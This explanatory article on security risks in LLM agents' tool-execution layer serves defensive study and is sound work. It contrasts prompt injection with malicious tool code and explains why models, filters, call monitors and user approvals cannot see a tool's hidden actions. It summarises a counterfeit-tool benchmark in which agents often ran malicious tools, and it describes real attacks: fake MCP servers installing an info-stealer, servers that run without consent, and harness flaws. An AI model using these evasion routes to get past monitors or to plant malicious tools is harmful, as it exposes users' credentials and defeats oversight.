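# Security of the tool-execution layer in LLM agents against malicious code

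## What is the tool-execution layer of an AI agent?

A large language model takes in and produces text, so it needs other software to edit a file or send an email. An *agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions in several steps. The *harness* is the program that sends the model text, reads its replies and runs other programs, called *tools*, when a reply requests them. A tool is ordinary code in Python, JavaScript or any other language, and the harness presents it to the model as a name, a description and a list of inputs.

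The *tool-execution layer* is everything that runs between the model's request for a tool and the text that comes back, including the tool's own code. This is where an agent touches real files, accounts and networks, so malicious code here can steal passwords or install software while the tool still does its advertised job. Research has mostly focused on other parts of the agent. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% concerned attacks on the model's input, while four papers (4.7%) concerned tool misuse, code injection and escapes from confinement. Some of the main studies of malicious tools came out after the review's December 2025 cutoff.

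### One tool call from start to finish

A simple, hypothetical tool called `tidy_spacing` removes doubled spaces and stray blank lines from a document. Its only input is the file's location. A user has installed it on a laptop and asks the agent to tidy the spacing in `report.txt`.

1. The harness sends the model the user's message together with the tool's name, description and input list. All of this becomes part of the *context*, the text the model can read at that moment.
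2. The model returns a structured request, which consists of the name `tidy_spacing` and the value `report.txt`. At this point nothing has happened to the file.
3. The harness compares the request with its permission rules and may ask the user to approve it.
4. The harness starts the tool's code, or passes the request to a copy that is already running. The operating system runs that code as a process under some user account. Each time the process tries to open a file, the operating system checks what the account may do.
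5. The code opens the file, fixes the spacing, saves the result and returns a line of text such as "Removed 214 extra spaces".
6. The harness adds that line to the conversation and sends it to the model, which either requests another tool or writes its answer to the user.

*How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own". The harness runs the requested tool and returns the result, repeating this for as long as the model's replies end in a tool request. Anthropic also states that Claude never receives the code behind a developer's tool, only the list of inputs and the returned result.

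Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this exchange. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an *MCP server*. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses a weather lookup as an example. The harness requests the list of tools, and the server returns the name `get_weather`, a one-line description and a required location input. The harness then sends a call with "New York" as the location, and the server returns a few lines on temperature and cloud, plus a flag for whether an error occurred. These messages don't include the tool's source code, which limits what the model, or anyone reading the conversation, can notice.

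The tool's author writes the description, and nothing in the Model Context Protocol ensures that it matches what the code does. The specification partly acknowledges this by requiring the harness to treat a server's optional notes on how a tool behaves as untrusted unless the server is trusted. It also recommends that the harness show a call's inputs before sending them and that a person be able to refuse any call. For `tidy_spacing`, that person would see a file name and reasonably approve the call.

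### What the tool needs and what it can reach

`tidy_spacing` needs to load its own program files and to read and write one document. It doesn't need network access. If the operating system limited it to those operations, malicious code inside it could do little more than ruin or falsify the document.

On a typical laptop the same process can reach far more:

| | Needed | Reachable in a common local set-up |
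|---|---|---|
| Files | `report.txt` and the tool's own program files | Every file the user's account can open, including other projects, saved keys and the agent's stored memory |
| Network | Nothing | Any address the laptop can connect to |
| Credentials | None | Keys in files and in environment variables |

A *credential* is a password, key or token that gives access to an account or service. *Environment variables* are named settings that the operating system gives a program when it starts, and developers often keep credentials in them. According to *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious tool code, an agent's memory, its reference documents and the user's credentials are often all in the device's file system, with the credentials commonly in a plain settings file called `.env`. A tool inherits the agent's access to all of this data.

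Hu and colleagues note that a tool typically has no access to the user's prompt or the record of earlier tool calls unless the agent passes them as inputs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes the same separation a design principle. The application that runs the agent keeps the full conversation and gives each server only the context it needs. But this principle covers messages, not files on disk. An agent's memory can include summaries of past conversations, and a local tool that receives none of the chat may still be able to open the file that holds them.

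When one program starts another, the new process normally runs under the same user account and gets a copy of the same environment variables, so none of this requires a bug or a careless setting. The operating system grants access by account and has no record that this process exists only to fix spacing. People run a coding agent with their own access because it has to edit their projects, run their build programs and log in to their services, and the tools it starts get that access too.

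The protocol's safety rules leave this default in place. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends warning users that local servers run with the same privileges as the program that launches them. It also recommends starting those servers in a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach, but it requires neither measure. It does require harnesses that offer one-click installation to show the exact start-up command and wait for the user's approval. However, a command that names a program reveals very little about the program's contents. A harness could therefore meet the consent requirement in full and still run `tidy_spacing` with access to everything the user owns.

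Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent, has a built-in sandbox. According to Anthropic, it restricts shell commands (the text commands an agent issues to the operating system), while MCP servers and the built-in file tools run directly on the user's machine. Anthropic writes elsewhere in the documentation that local MCP servers and various helper programs run with the user's "full access". Users can restrict these too by running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine. The third-party guide *Claude Code Sandboxing* reports that, by default, even commands inside the built-in sandbox can open the folder of remote-login keys and the file of Amazon cloud credentials, and that they inherit any tokens in the environment.

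An approval prompt lets the user decide whether a tool call runs, while a sandbox limits what the code can access once it is running. Without a sandbox, a user who approves `tidy_spacing` for one document lets all of the program's code run with the full permissions of their account.

### The forms that tools take

Developers package tools in several ways. For security, it matters where the code runs in each case and with whose permissions.

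| Form | Where the code runs | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Function inside the harness | In the harness's own process | The harness's, which on a laptop are usually the user's |
| Local MCP server | In a separate process on the user's machine | Usually the user's |
| Remote MCP server | On the machine of whoever operates it | The operator's, plus any account access the user has granted |
| Skill with scripts | Wherever the agent runs commands | The user's on a laptop, a sandbox's on some hosted services |
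| Plugin | Wherever each of its parts runs | Those of each part |
| Package | Inside the program that loads it | The same as that program's |

According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool use with Claude involves functions that developers write into their own applications. Anthropic also runs a few tools, such as web search and a code runner, on its own servers, where a fault would not directly affect the user's laptop.

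A local MCP server is a program on the user's own computer, though the word "server" misleads many newcomers. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the part of the standard for local connections, specifies that the harness launches the server as a subprocess and the two exchange messages as single lines of text through the standard input and output channels that every program has. These channels do not limit what else the subprocess does.

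A remote server runs on someone else's machine and cannot open `report.txt`. The harness would have to send it the report's text, and the server's operator could keep a copy. A malicious remote tool therefore threatens whatever the agent sends it and any accounts the user has linked to it. That may be a lot, but the tool does not start with access to the user's disk. The user also knows little about what handles the calls. Since the July 2026 version of the standard, every request carries all the information needed to process it, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, so any copy of the server can answer and two consecutive calls may go to different machines.

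A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. As a skill, `tidy_spacing` would be a page of text on when and how to clean up a document, plus a script to do the cleaning. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts skills, which execute locally with the user's privileges, with MCP tools, whose code it describes as running on separately administered servers. That contrast holds for remote MCP servers, but a local one runs much as a skill's script does.

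The same skill can be fairly safe in one product and dangerous in another. The security company Pluto Security points out that a skill runs in a sandbox when used through the Claude API, but with the full privileges of the local machine when Claude Code runs it. A reviewer who tests a skill only through the API has not tested what it can do with those privileges.

Skills have also spread quickly. Claude Code introduced them in October 2025, and by January 2026 Liu and colleagues could collect 98,380 from two public registries, including 73,193 from skillsmp. Hu and colleagues put skillsmp at more than 934,000. The two teams may have counted differently, so the growth rate is uncertain, but by either count the registry is too large for people to check by hand.

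*Plugins* are bundles that can add skills, MCP servers and *hooks* (commands the harness runs automatically at set moments) to Claude Code. Anthropic notes that installing a plugin also installs any other plugins it depends on. One approval can therefore cover code from several authors. Some of this code runs before the model has requested anything, because a plugin's MCP servers start as soon as the user enables the plugin, according to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*.

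All these forms rely on *packages*, which are code that programmers download instead of writing their own. If `tidy_spacing` handles word-processor files, it probably loads a package to read them, and that package loads others. Operating systems normally set permissions for a whole process, so a package running inside the tool can access everything the tool can, even if its only purpose is to decode a file format.

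### Prompt injection and malicious tool code

The best-known attack on agents is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker changes what the model does by placing instructions in text it reads. Suppose `report.txt` contains an instruction for AI assistants to email the document to a stranger. If the agent follows it, the attack has succeeded, even though every tool worked as described.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) defines injection more narrowly. Indirect injection occurs when an agent follows instructions from a source without authority, such as a web page, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Direct injection comes from an authorised user whose input conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as those of the company that deployed the agent. The paper objects to the common definition, which counts any instruction inside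 a document or tool result as an attack, because it also covers instructions the user wants the agent to follow, such as a to-do list in a file that the user asks the agent to work through.

Their model of an agent also makes it easy to locate the difference between injection and malicious code. At step $t$ the language model $f$ produces an action $a_t$ from the user's prompt $p$, the record of earlier steps $\mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}$ and the stored memory $M_t$:

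$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

The outside world then moves from state $E_{t-1}$ to state $E_t$ and returns an observation:

$$(E_t, \text{obs}_t) = h(E_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Prompt injection changes the input to $f$, whereas malicious tool code is inside $h$. A harmless version of `tidy_spacing` and a malicious one can have the same action and return the same observation about 214 spaces, but $E_t$ differs because the malicious version has copied the user's keys to a stranger's computer. Siu and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers who modify code directly, so their definitions of injection do not cover this case.

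A model that perfectly resists prompt injection could therefore still call the malicious version. The user asked for clean spacing and the tool cleans spacing, so choosing it is the right decision given everything in the model's context.

Attackers can combine the two methods. Hu and colleagues discuss tools with instructions injected into their descriptions, so that the model picks them over legitimate ones and then their code does the damage. Skills make this especially easy because the same folder holds instructions for the model and scripts for the computer to run.

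### Tools as part of the software supply chain

Malicious tool code usually arrives because the user installed it. In a *software supply-chain attack*, the attacker tampers with something the victim obtains on purpose, such as a program, an update or a package, and the victim installs it as usual. The author of `tidy_spacing` may have been dishonest from the start, someone may have taken over the author's account, or someone may have tampered with a package it depends on that the author has never looked at. Red Hat, the enterprise software company, warns that an attacker who can modify the source code of any MCP component can compromise its users, and advises developers to verify the integrity of every dependency.

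Malicious packages were a serious problem before agents existed. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, which found that 74.8% of malicious packages reached end users. They argue that agents leave the attacker with less to do after installation. Ordinary malware often has to exploit a flaw to get the access it needs, whereas a skill starts with the user's privileges.

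Agents can also install software themselves. The security company SentinelOne describes a case in which a marketplace skill steers a coding assistant to a harmful version of a software library. The library loads and the example code runs without error. The skill stays enabled in later sessions, where it can influence further installations. Users have few outside checks to rely on. In *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, Kapner (2026) describes a plugin marketplace with no central vetting, no code signing (a cryptographic proof of who published a program) and no sandbox at run time, and adds that most developers install plugins without reading the source code.

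## Why can a model and its filters miss what a tool does?

Suppose a malicious copy of `tidy_spacing` cleans up `report.txt` as advertised but also opens `.env`, the settings file that holds the user's credentials. Several people and programs might notice the extra file access, but they get different information about the call.

| Observer | What it receives | Does this include the opening of `.env`? |
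|---|---|---|
| Model | The tool's name, description and input list, then the reply "Removed 214 extra spaces" | No |
| Prompt filter | Text on its way into the model, including the tool's reply | No |
| Monitor of tool calls | The name `tidy_spacing`, the value `report.txt` and usually the reply | No |
| User approving the call | The tool's name and `report.txt`, before the code runs | No |
| Operating-system log | Files the process opened and programs it started | Yes, if someone has switched on logging of file access |
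| Network log | The time, address and size of each connection | No. If the tool also sends the credentials out, the log has a connection, usually with encrypted contents |

The model, the filter, the call monitor and the user all work from text that passes between the model and the harness. That text is the same whether or not the tool opens `.env`. The operating-system log records when the tool opens the file, but a program that deploys a website may have a legitimate reason to do so, so the entry looks suspicious only to someone who knows what the process was for.

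Logs can also fail to link an event to the agent that caused it. *AgentLoupe* (2026), a proposal for tracing system events back to an agent's conversation, gives the example of an agent that sets up a scheduled job at an attacker's request. The operating system's scheduler starts the job an hour later. The job's network connection looks like an isolated event unless the monitoring software has tracked the files that connect it to the agent.

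A defence's timing also affects what it can detect. *Cordon* (2026), which proposes checking an agent's whole task before its effects become permanent, sorts existing defences by when they act. An early check can prevent damage but has less behaviour to examine than a later one, which may come too late to undo the damage. User approval is one of the earliest checks, because the user decides before the tool's code has done anything.

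An agent's record of its own calls is incomplete. According to *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), a call is handed over five times on its way to the program, passing through components such as the harness, an interpreter and the operating system. The record doesn't show what each component received, so if one of them alters the call, an investigator who has only the record will blame the model.

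*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested an automatic monitor that reads only such records. The researchers corrupted 374 tool calls in ways that still fitted the tools' input formats. The monitor's first layer flagged 3.2% of those runs and 3.5% of the same tasks without corruption, so it was no help in detecting the corrupted calls. These were errors rather than attacks, and the monitor used no language model. A smarter monitor might do better, since the records did contain wrong calls. In the `tidy_spacing` case, however, the record contains a correct call and a correct reply, so even a smarter monitor would have no wrong call to find.

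### What model training and filters cover

Alignment training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and ignore hostile instructions in the material it reads. Developers add external filters that look for the same problems. Both defenses have become fairly effective.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. Without additional safeguards, the model refused 90.3% of the time when Claude Code was given 61 malicious requests, including requests for help writing malware, ten times each. Training a model to refuse such requests protects against a user with bad intentions, but the owner of `report.txt` hasn't asked for anything malicious.

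Anthropic reports prompt injection results from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models and tried them in 37 scenarios. The chance of a successful attack on Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. In scenarios involving tool use, it was 0.0% even with 15 attempts. Among other developers' models, the lowest rate with 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

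Attackers who adapt do much better. Gray Swan also trained an attacking system on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic's extra detectors reduced these figures to 2.05% and 18 scenarios. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive because a real attacker usually can't practise on the target and risks detection with every attempt.

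The detectors, which Anthropic calls probes, inspect tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. In Claude Code's default mode, a separate classifier blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers. This is a sensible design against prompt injection, but the malicious `tidy_spacing` doesn't have to defeat either layer, because its reply contains no instruction and the call that starts it is ordinary. The 0.0% for tool use measures resistance to hostile text that arrives through tools, not safety against malicious tools.

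Other recent models are also hard to hijack with text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection evaluation. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The two companies use different attacks and scenarios, so these results don't show whose model is harder to hijack.

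Developers also monitor what their models do over a whole task. OpenAI describes "universal monitoring of full trajectories" for its internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This should help detect a model that plans something harmful, but if a tool steals something without the model's knowledge, the model's reasoning won't mention the theft, even if that reasoning is honest.

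Siu and colleagues call an agent's action secure if the agent is pursuing an authorised goal, the action serves that goal, the instructions come from a trusted source, and information flows only where permissions allow. The call to `tidy_spacing` meets the first three conditions, but malicious code in the tool violates the fourth. A checker can detect the violation only if it has evidence of the flow, and a flow inside the tool doesn't appear in the record of earlier steps. Siu and colleagues' full definition of context also includes the state of the outside world, and a checker with access to that state could in principle catch the theft.

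### Why a correct output can't settle the question

*SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge who sees only a user's request $q$, the input $x$ and the tool's output $y$ cannot distinguish a clean run from a compromised one if all three are the same in both. In the compromised run, the tool returns the same correct $y$ but also does something the task forbids, such as sending the user's document to a stranger. Because the judge receives the same $(q, x, y)$ in both cases, its scores have the same distribution. If a run is equally likely to be clean or compromised, no such judge can classify it correctly more than half the time.

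To prove this, let $r$ be the probability that the judge answers "compromised" after receiving $(q, x, y)$. A judge with a fixed rule has $r = 0$ or $r = 1$, and one that partly guesses has something in between. Because the two runs supply the same three items, $r$ is the same for both. The judge is right with probability $r$ on the compromised run and $1 - r$ on the clean one, so its overall accuracy is

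$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - r) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The mathematics is simple, but it depends on two assumptions. First, the malicious and harmless versions of the tool must produce identical outputs. If the malicious version of `tidy_spacing` printed an odd warning or left one space too many, a careful judge might be able to tell them apart. Second, the judge must not have the tool's code, its running time or a log of what it did.

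The assumption of equal odds affects only the figure of one half. If 1 tool in 100 is malicious, a judge that always answers "clean" is right 99% of the time but catches no malicious tools. Whatever the starting odds, seeing the output gives the judge no reason to change them.

The same proof works for a judge with more information, as long as the additional information is also the same in both runs. For `tidy_spacing`, the tool's description, the call, the reply and the model's reasoning are all the same in both runs, so the proof covers the model, the prompt filter, the call monitor and the user in the table above. A more intelligent observer would do no better, because the text it sees is identical.

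### Scoring the result and the process separately

Tests of agents commonly check whether the agent completed the task. Xu and colleagues' benchmark also checks what happened during the run. Each task has a list of forbidden effects, and the agent works in a sandbox that records any that occur. They call a tool a *functional counterfeit* if it returns the same output as the benign tools on every test input but also causes a forbidden effect each time.

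For trial $i$, *task success* $T_i$ is 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. $H_i$ is 1 if a forbidden effect occurred. *Safe utility* counts only the successes that had no forbidden effect:

$$SU_i = T_i\,(1 - H_i)$$

The *counterfeit execution rate* (CER) is the share of trials in which the counterfeit ran. By construction nothing else in the benchmark causes the forbidden effect, so this is the average of $H_i$ over the $N$ trials:

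$$CER = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} H_i$$

The *outcome-to-execution gap* (OEG) is the share of trials that produced a correct output through a compromised run. It equals average task success minus average safe utility:

$$OEG = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} T_i H_i = \overline{T} - \overline{SU}$$

For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 produced a correct output in all 75 of its trials, so a conventional test would give it 100%. It ran the counterfeit in 22 of those trials, so its CER is $22/75$, or 29.3%. The other 53 trials were correct and clean, so its safe utility is $53/75$, or 70.7%, which leaves a gap of 29.3 percentage points.

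| Model (75 trials each) | Task success | CER | Safe utility | OEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100.0% | 29.3% | 70.7% | 29.3% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 89.3% | 30.7% | 58.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.0% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

CER and OEG are equal in every row because every counterfeit that ran also did its advertised job. CER alone isn't enough to judge a model. Llama 4 Maverick's CER is 5.3%, much lower than Kimi's, but it completed only six tasks, and four of those went through the counterfeit.

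### How agents chose between clean and counterfeit tools

Xu and colleagues based their benchmark on a real case. A repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, copied OpenAI's tool for removing personal information and added an *information stealer*, malware that collects passwords and similar data. In the benchmark, an agent gets an ordinary request and must find a tool for it. The five main tasks are redacting a document, transcribing speech, fetching a research paper, unpacking an archive and converting a table.

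A search returns three tools with similar names, two benign and one counterfeit. Their descriptions and inputs match, and the researchers ran every tool beforehand to confirm that the outputs were the same. In the redaction, transcription and paper tasks, the counterfeit makes an unnecessary connection back to the same machine, a harmless stand-in for sending data to an attacker. In the archive task it writes a file outside the permitted folder, and in the table task it reads an unrelated file.

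The agent can list and read each tool's files before installing anything. The request doesn't mention security, and none of the tools contains an instruction aimed at the model, so the study doesn't test prompt injection. It covers 7,549 trials with 20 model releases and eight harnesses. The models include GPT-5.6 Sol but no Claude or Gemini model, so the results don't cover all the leading systems.

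The original experiment used four models and 15 task instances, and placed the counterfeit first, second and third in the list equally often. All 180 outputs were correct. Agents ran the counterfeit in 27 of the 60 trials where it came first and in none of the other 120. In a repeat with new trials, they ran it in 17 of 60 when it came first, one of 60 when it came second and none when it came third. Across all 20 models, they ran it 162 times out of 500 in first place, 2 out of 500 in second and 3 out of 500 in third.

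A tool's position in the results carried no information about its safety, because the researchers assigned the positions. Position mattered because many agents inspected only the top result. All 27 counterfeit runs in the original experiment occurred in the 79 trials where the agent inspected a single tool, and none in the 101 where it compared all three. This doesn't prove that comparing tools kept those agents safe, because the agents chose how much to inspect, and more careful agents may differ in other ways.

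The researchers therefore also added one sentence to the prompt telling agents how to choose, and repeated the trials in which the counterfeit came first. When that sentence told them to compare all three tools, counterfeit runs fell from 27 of 60 to none. The 95% confidence interval for this 45-point reduction is 36.7 to 53.3 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

In a larger set of 323 matched trials, agents ran the counterfeit 132 times when given no added instruction. That fell to 82 when they were told to inspect the tool they had selected, 74 when asked whether each external action was necessary, 54 when told in general terms to deliberate before choosing, and 24 when told to compare all three tools. Comparing also worked better than deliberating across eight harnesses with Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.7 Plus, where agents ran the counterfeit in 14 of 192 trials when told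 to compare and 69 of 192 when told to deliberate.

Seven of the 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, never ran the counterfeit when they had three tools to choose from. Xu and colleagues also tested these seven with a single tool, so that they had nothing to compare it with. Each model had 25 trials with a benign tool and 25 with its counterfeit. The models ran the benign tool in all 175 trials and the counterfeit in 55 of 175. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the counterfeit in 3 of its 25 trials and Kimi K3 in 14. The single-tool test is probably closer to everyday use than a choice of three matched tools, since a user has often installed only one tool for a given job.

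### What changes when the model reads the code

Xu and colleagues conclude that the seven models' perfect scores reflect the availability of safe alternatives rather than an ability to reject counterfeits. That seems too harsh. The counterfeit and benign tools differed only in their code, yet the models ran every benign tool and left 120 of the 175 counterfeits unused. Something in the code must have led them to avoid the counterfeit in most of those cases. The proposition about outputs doesn't apply to these models, because they had read more than the output.

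Whether a model notices a malicious tool therefore depends on what the harness shows it and what the model inspects. Even so, a model that misses 31% of counterfeits would be a poor choice as the only safeguard for a user's credentials.

An agent may also read harmful code and still run it. In the trials where the counterfeit came first and the agent had no comparison instruction, all 27 failures happened after the agent had inspected the counterfeit, with the harmful statement visible in its context. One possible explanation, which the experiments don't establish, is that an agent with an ordinary request reads a file to learn how to use it, and that seeing a second tool do the same job without the extra connection makes the connection stand out.

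The evidence may also be outside the main file, since most programs consist of several files, with the main file loading others. Across Xu and colleagues' trials of the deliberation and comparison instructions, agents ran the counterfeit in 21% of cases when the harmful statement was in the main file, 25% when it was in a file the main file loads, and 29% when it was one file deeper. Comparison worked better than deliberation at each depth, but it also became less effective as the statement moved deeper.

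The researchers then added a controller that blocked a tool from running until the agent had inspected every local file the tool could load. Only one counterfeit ran in 132 trials. This is the strongest evidence for reading code, though the test programs were small and had at most two steps between the main file and the harmful statement.

Models did worse with real software packages. Xu and colleagues took nine open-source Python packages, made a counterfeit by adding the harmless test connection to one package at a time, and let six newer models choose among three packages for the same job. Five of the six had a perfect record on the main benchmark. With the real packages, the six models ran the counterfeit in 36 of 162 trials when told to deliberate and in 26 of 162 when told to compare, a difference that could be chance. The real packages probably had much more code to read, which would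 explain the drop from the benchmark, but the study doesn't separate this from other differences.

Comparison also failed to help on two tasks outside the main set, editing a settings file and making a thumbnail image. In these tasks, the counterfeit changed file metadata without permission or started an unnecessary program. Agents ran it in 26 of 60 trials with deliberation and 25 of 60 with comparison. These effects are less obviously harmful than an unexplained network connection, which may be why the older models in this test often did not reject the tool. Six newer models ran the counterfeit only once in 120 trials on the same two tasks, even though the harmful statement was two files deep. Models are clearly getting better at rejecting counterfeit tools, at least when the programs are small.

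All of these agents had an explicit chance to read each tool's files before installing it. An ordinary tool call doesn't include that step. A coding agent could look for the source of a local `tidy_spacing` on the disk, but it would have to decide to do so while handling a request about spacing. If the tool is on a remote MCP server, the agent normally can't read the code.

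## Can tool code run without a decision by the model?

Tool code can run without the model choosing it, although in Xu and colleagues' experiments a counterfeit tool ran only after an agent had chosen it. A local MCP server runs its own code as soon as the harness starts it, usually before the model has requested a tool. A faulty harness can also run a tool at the request of someone other than the model.

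Siu and colleagues describe an agent as a model $f$ that chooses each action and an outside world $h$ that responds to it. Neither case fits this description, because start-up code changes the world before the model chooses its first action $a_1$, and a faulty harness gives $h$ an action that $f$ never produced. Training changes only $f$, so even a perfectly trained model would not prevent either case.

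### Code that runs when a tool server starts

A harness can't offer a server's tools to the model until it knows what they are. With a local server, it normally finds out by starting the program and asking it:

1. The user adds the server to the agent's settings.
2. The harness starts the server as a process with the user's permissions.
3. The server's start-up code runs.
4. The harness requests the list of tools and puts their names and descriptions in the model's context.
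5. The model may request a tool, and the harness may ask the user to approve the call.

Malicious code in step 3 runs before the model has received the tool's name. Legitimate servers also load packages and connect to services at start-up, so activity at this point isn't suspicious in itself.

Criminals have used this gap. On 26 November 2026 the application-security company Apiiro published an analysis of an operation it calls MIOU, which included two malicious MCP servers on GitHub. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), the servers posed as helpers for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster, offering to check a user's trading volume and the points that count towards token giveaways. A user had to copy a server from GitHub and connect it to an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline.

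Apiiro tested the attack on an isolated Windows machine. The malware was already running by the time the agent called any tool, so a user who refused that call would have been too late. The server fetched its payload about 18 seconds after starting, and about 7 seconds after a later start, presumably because it had already installed the packages it needed. In either case, the theft could begin while the user was still typing a first request. The attack did not include instructions aimed at the model or rely on a flaw in the agents.

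One part of the payload was an information stealer called Beretta, which Apiiro had not found in any earlier report. It targets about 200 browsers, wallets and other applications, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026). The other part watched the clipboard and, when a user copied a cryptocurrency address to make a payment, replaced it with one of 23 addresses belonging to the attackers.

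Those 23 addresses had received about $49,900 at 16 November prices, after Apiiro excluded transfers between the attackers' own wallets. This isn't a count of victims' losses, and Apiiro published no number of victims. It is also a poor guide to how much the MCP servers earned, because only two of MIOU's 36 live repositories (project folders on GitHub) were MCP servers when Apiiro reported it. The others included trading bots and wallet tools. The clipboard figure also omits anything the attackers took using passwords or wallet keys that the stealer collected.

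Careful users could easily have been misled. A MIOU repository came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might run. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked like part of a batch of fake accounts. A bot had made 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded changes to the code, which made the projects look active. The attackers distributed nothing through package registries, so scanners that watch those registries had nothing to examine. GitHub had removed 17 repositories by 26 November, but ThreatRoundup reports that the operation was still adding new ones two days later.

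MIOU's victims chose to install the server, but a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), allowed a server to start without that choice. The cloud-security company Wiz discovered the flaw (CVE-2026-12957). Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* explains that Amazon Q started the MCP servers named in a project folder's settings when a developer opened the folder and activated the assistant. The servers inherited the developer's environment variables, including any cloud credentials. In Wiz's test, a command started this way picked up the developer's active AWS session.

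Developers often open strangers' projects. Wiz mentions fake job interviews, a known North Korean tactic, in which the interviewer asks a candidate to download and run a coding test. With this flaw, malicious code could run even if the candidate never ran the test.

Wiz and AWS disagree about whether the user gave consent. Wiz writes that there was "no prompt, no consent, no workspace trust check". AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) states that the attack requires the user to trust the workspace (the open project) when prompted. The Hacker News (2026) describes Wiz's complaint more narrowly, as the lack of a separate consent step for the MCP servers, which is compatible with AWS's account. Even if AWS is right, users who want to work on a project will usually agree to trust it, and they do so without seeing the commands it will start.

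Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April 2026, and AWS deployed a fix on 12 May. Amazon Q now warns the developer about an untrusted MCP server and lets them reject its command. The flaw affected four Amazon Q plugins for different code editors because they all included the same faulty component. Version 1.65.0 of that component fixes the flaw, but AWS recommends at least 1.69.0, which also fixes a second flaw involving links to files outside the project.

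Wiz also recommends giving each new process only the environment variables it needs. This would protect some credentials even when the developer approves a malicious command at the new prompt, though a server could still read credentials from files.

The weakness is older than AI agents. Wiz lists related flaws from 2020 in Visual Studio Code, the editor in which it tested Amazon Q, and from 2021 in an extension for npm, the main JavaScript package system. It also lists two flaws in Claude Code and one each in the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf. According to Wiz, all of these products acted on a project's settings without first getting consent.

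### Harnesses that ran tools the model had not requested

A harness is supposed to run a tool only when the model's reply requests it. At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, researchers disclosed a group of flaws, called CoreBreak, that let tools run without such a request, according to ThreatCluster's *CoreBreak Vulnerability Exposes AI Agent Frameworks to Unauthorized Tool Use* (2026). The flaws affected software from AWS, Google and the web-hosting company Vercel. trackr.live's *CoreBreak* counts four flaws and attributes them all to the harness's failure to check that a tool request was genuine.

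Suppose a shop's support agent has a refund tool. Customers can send messages to the agent, and the model decides whether a complaint deserves a refund. A customer who can make the harness run the tool directly gets the refund without the model considering the complaint. A filter that inspects the model's replies would not catch this, because there is no reply to inspect.

| Product and flaw | What an attacker needed | What an attacker could do | Fix |
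|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock AgentCore harness, CVE-2026-18830 | A login with access to the harness | Run any tool set up on that harness | Applied on AWS's servers by 31 July 2026 |
| Google Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python, CVE-2026-18236 | A way to alter the session history | Run tools without authorisation | Version 2.5.0, 16 July |
| Vercel adapter for Codex, CVE-2026-64650 | Code running in the agent's sandbox on Linux, during a session with tools outside the sandbox | Run any of those outside tools | Version 1.0.29 |
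| Vercel adapter for OpenCode, CVE-2026-64651 | The same | The same | Version 1.0.28 |

AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a flaw that let a logged-in user run tools while bypassing the model "and associated security controls". The damage depended on what the customer had connected. A harness with only a weather lookup, for example, could do little harm. AWS fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers of the managed service don't have to do anything.

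Google's flaw was in a safety feature. ADK can pause before a sensitive action and wait for someone to confirm it, and an attacker could forge that confirmation. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists three checks that the software did not make:

- whether the tool belonged to the agent that was running it
- whether the tool needed confirmation at all
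- whether the confirmed inputs matched the original tool call

Without the third check, a person's approval of one action does not guarantee anything about the action that follows. Google rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, assuming that an attacker needs no special privileges. That rating may overstate the danger for some applications, because the attacker must be able to alter the session history, which not every application lets outsiders do.

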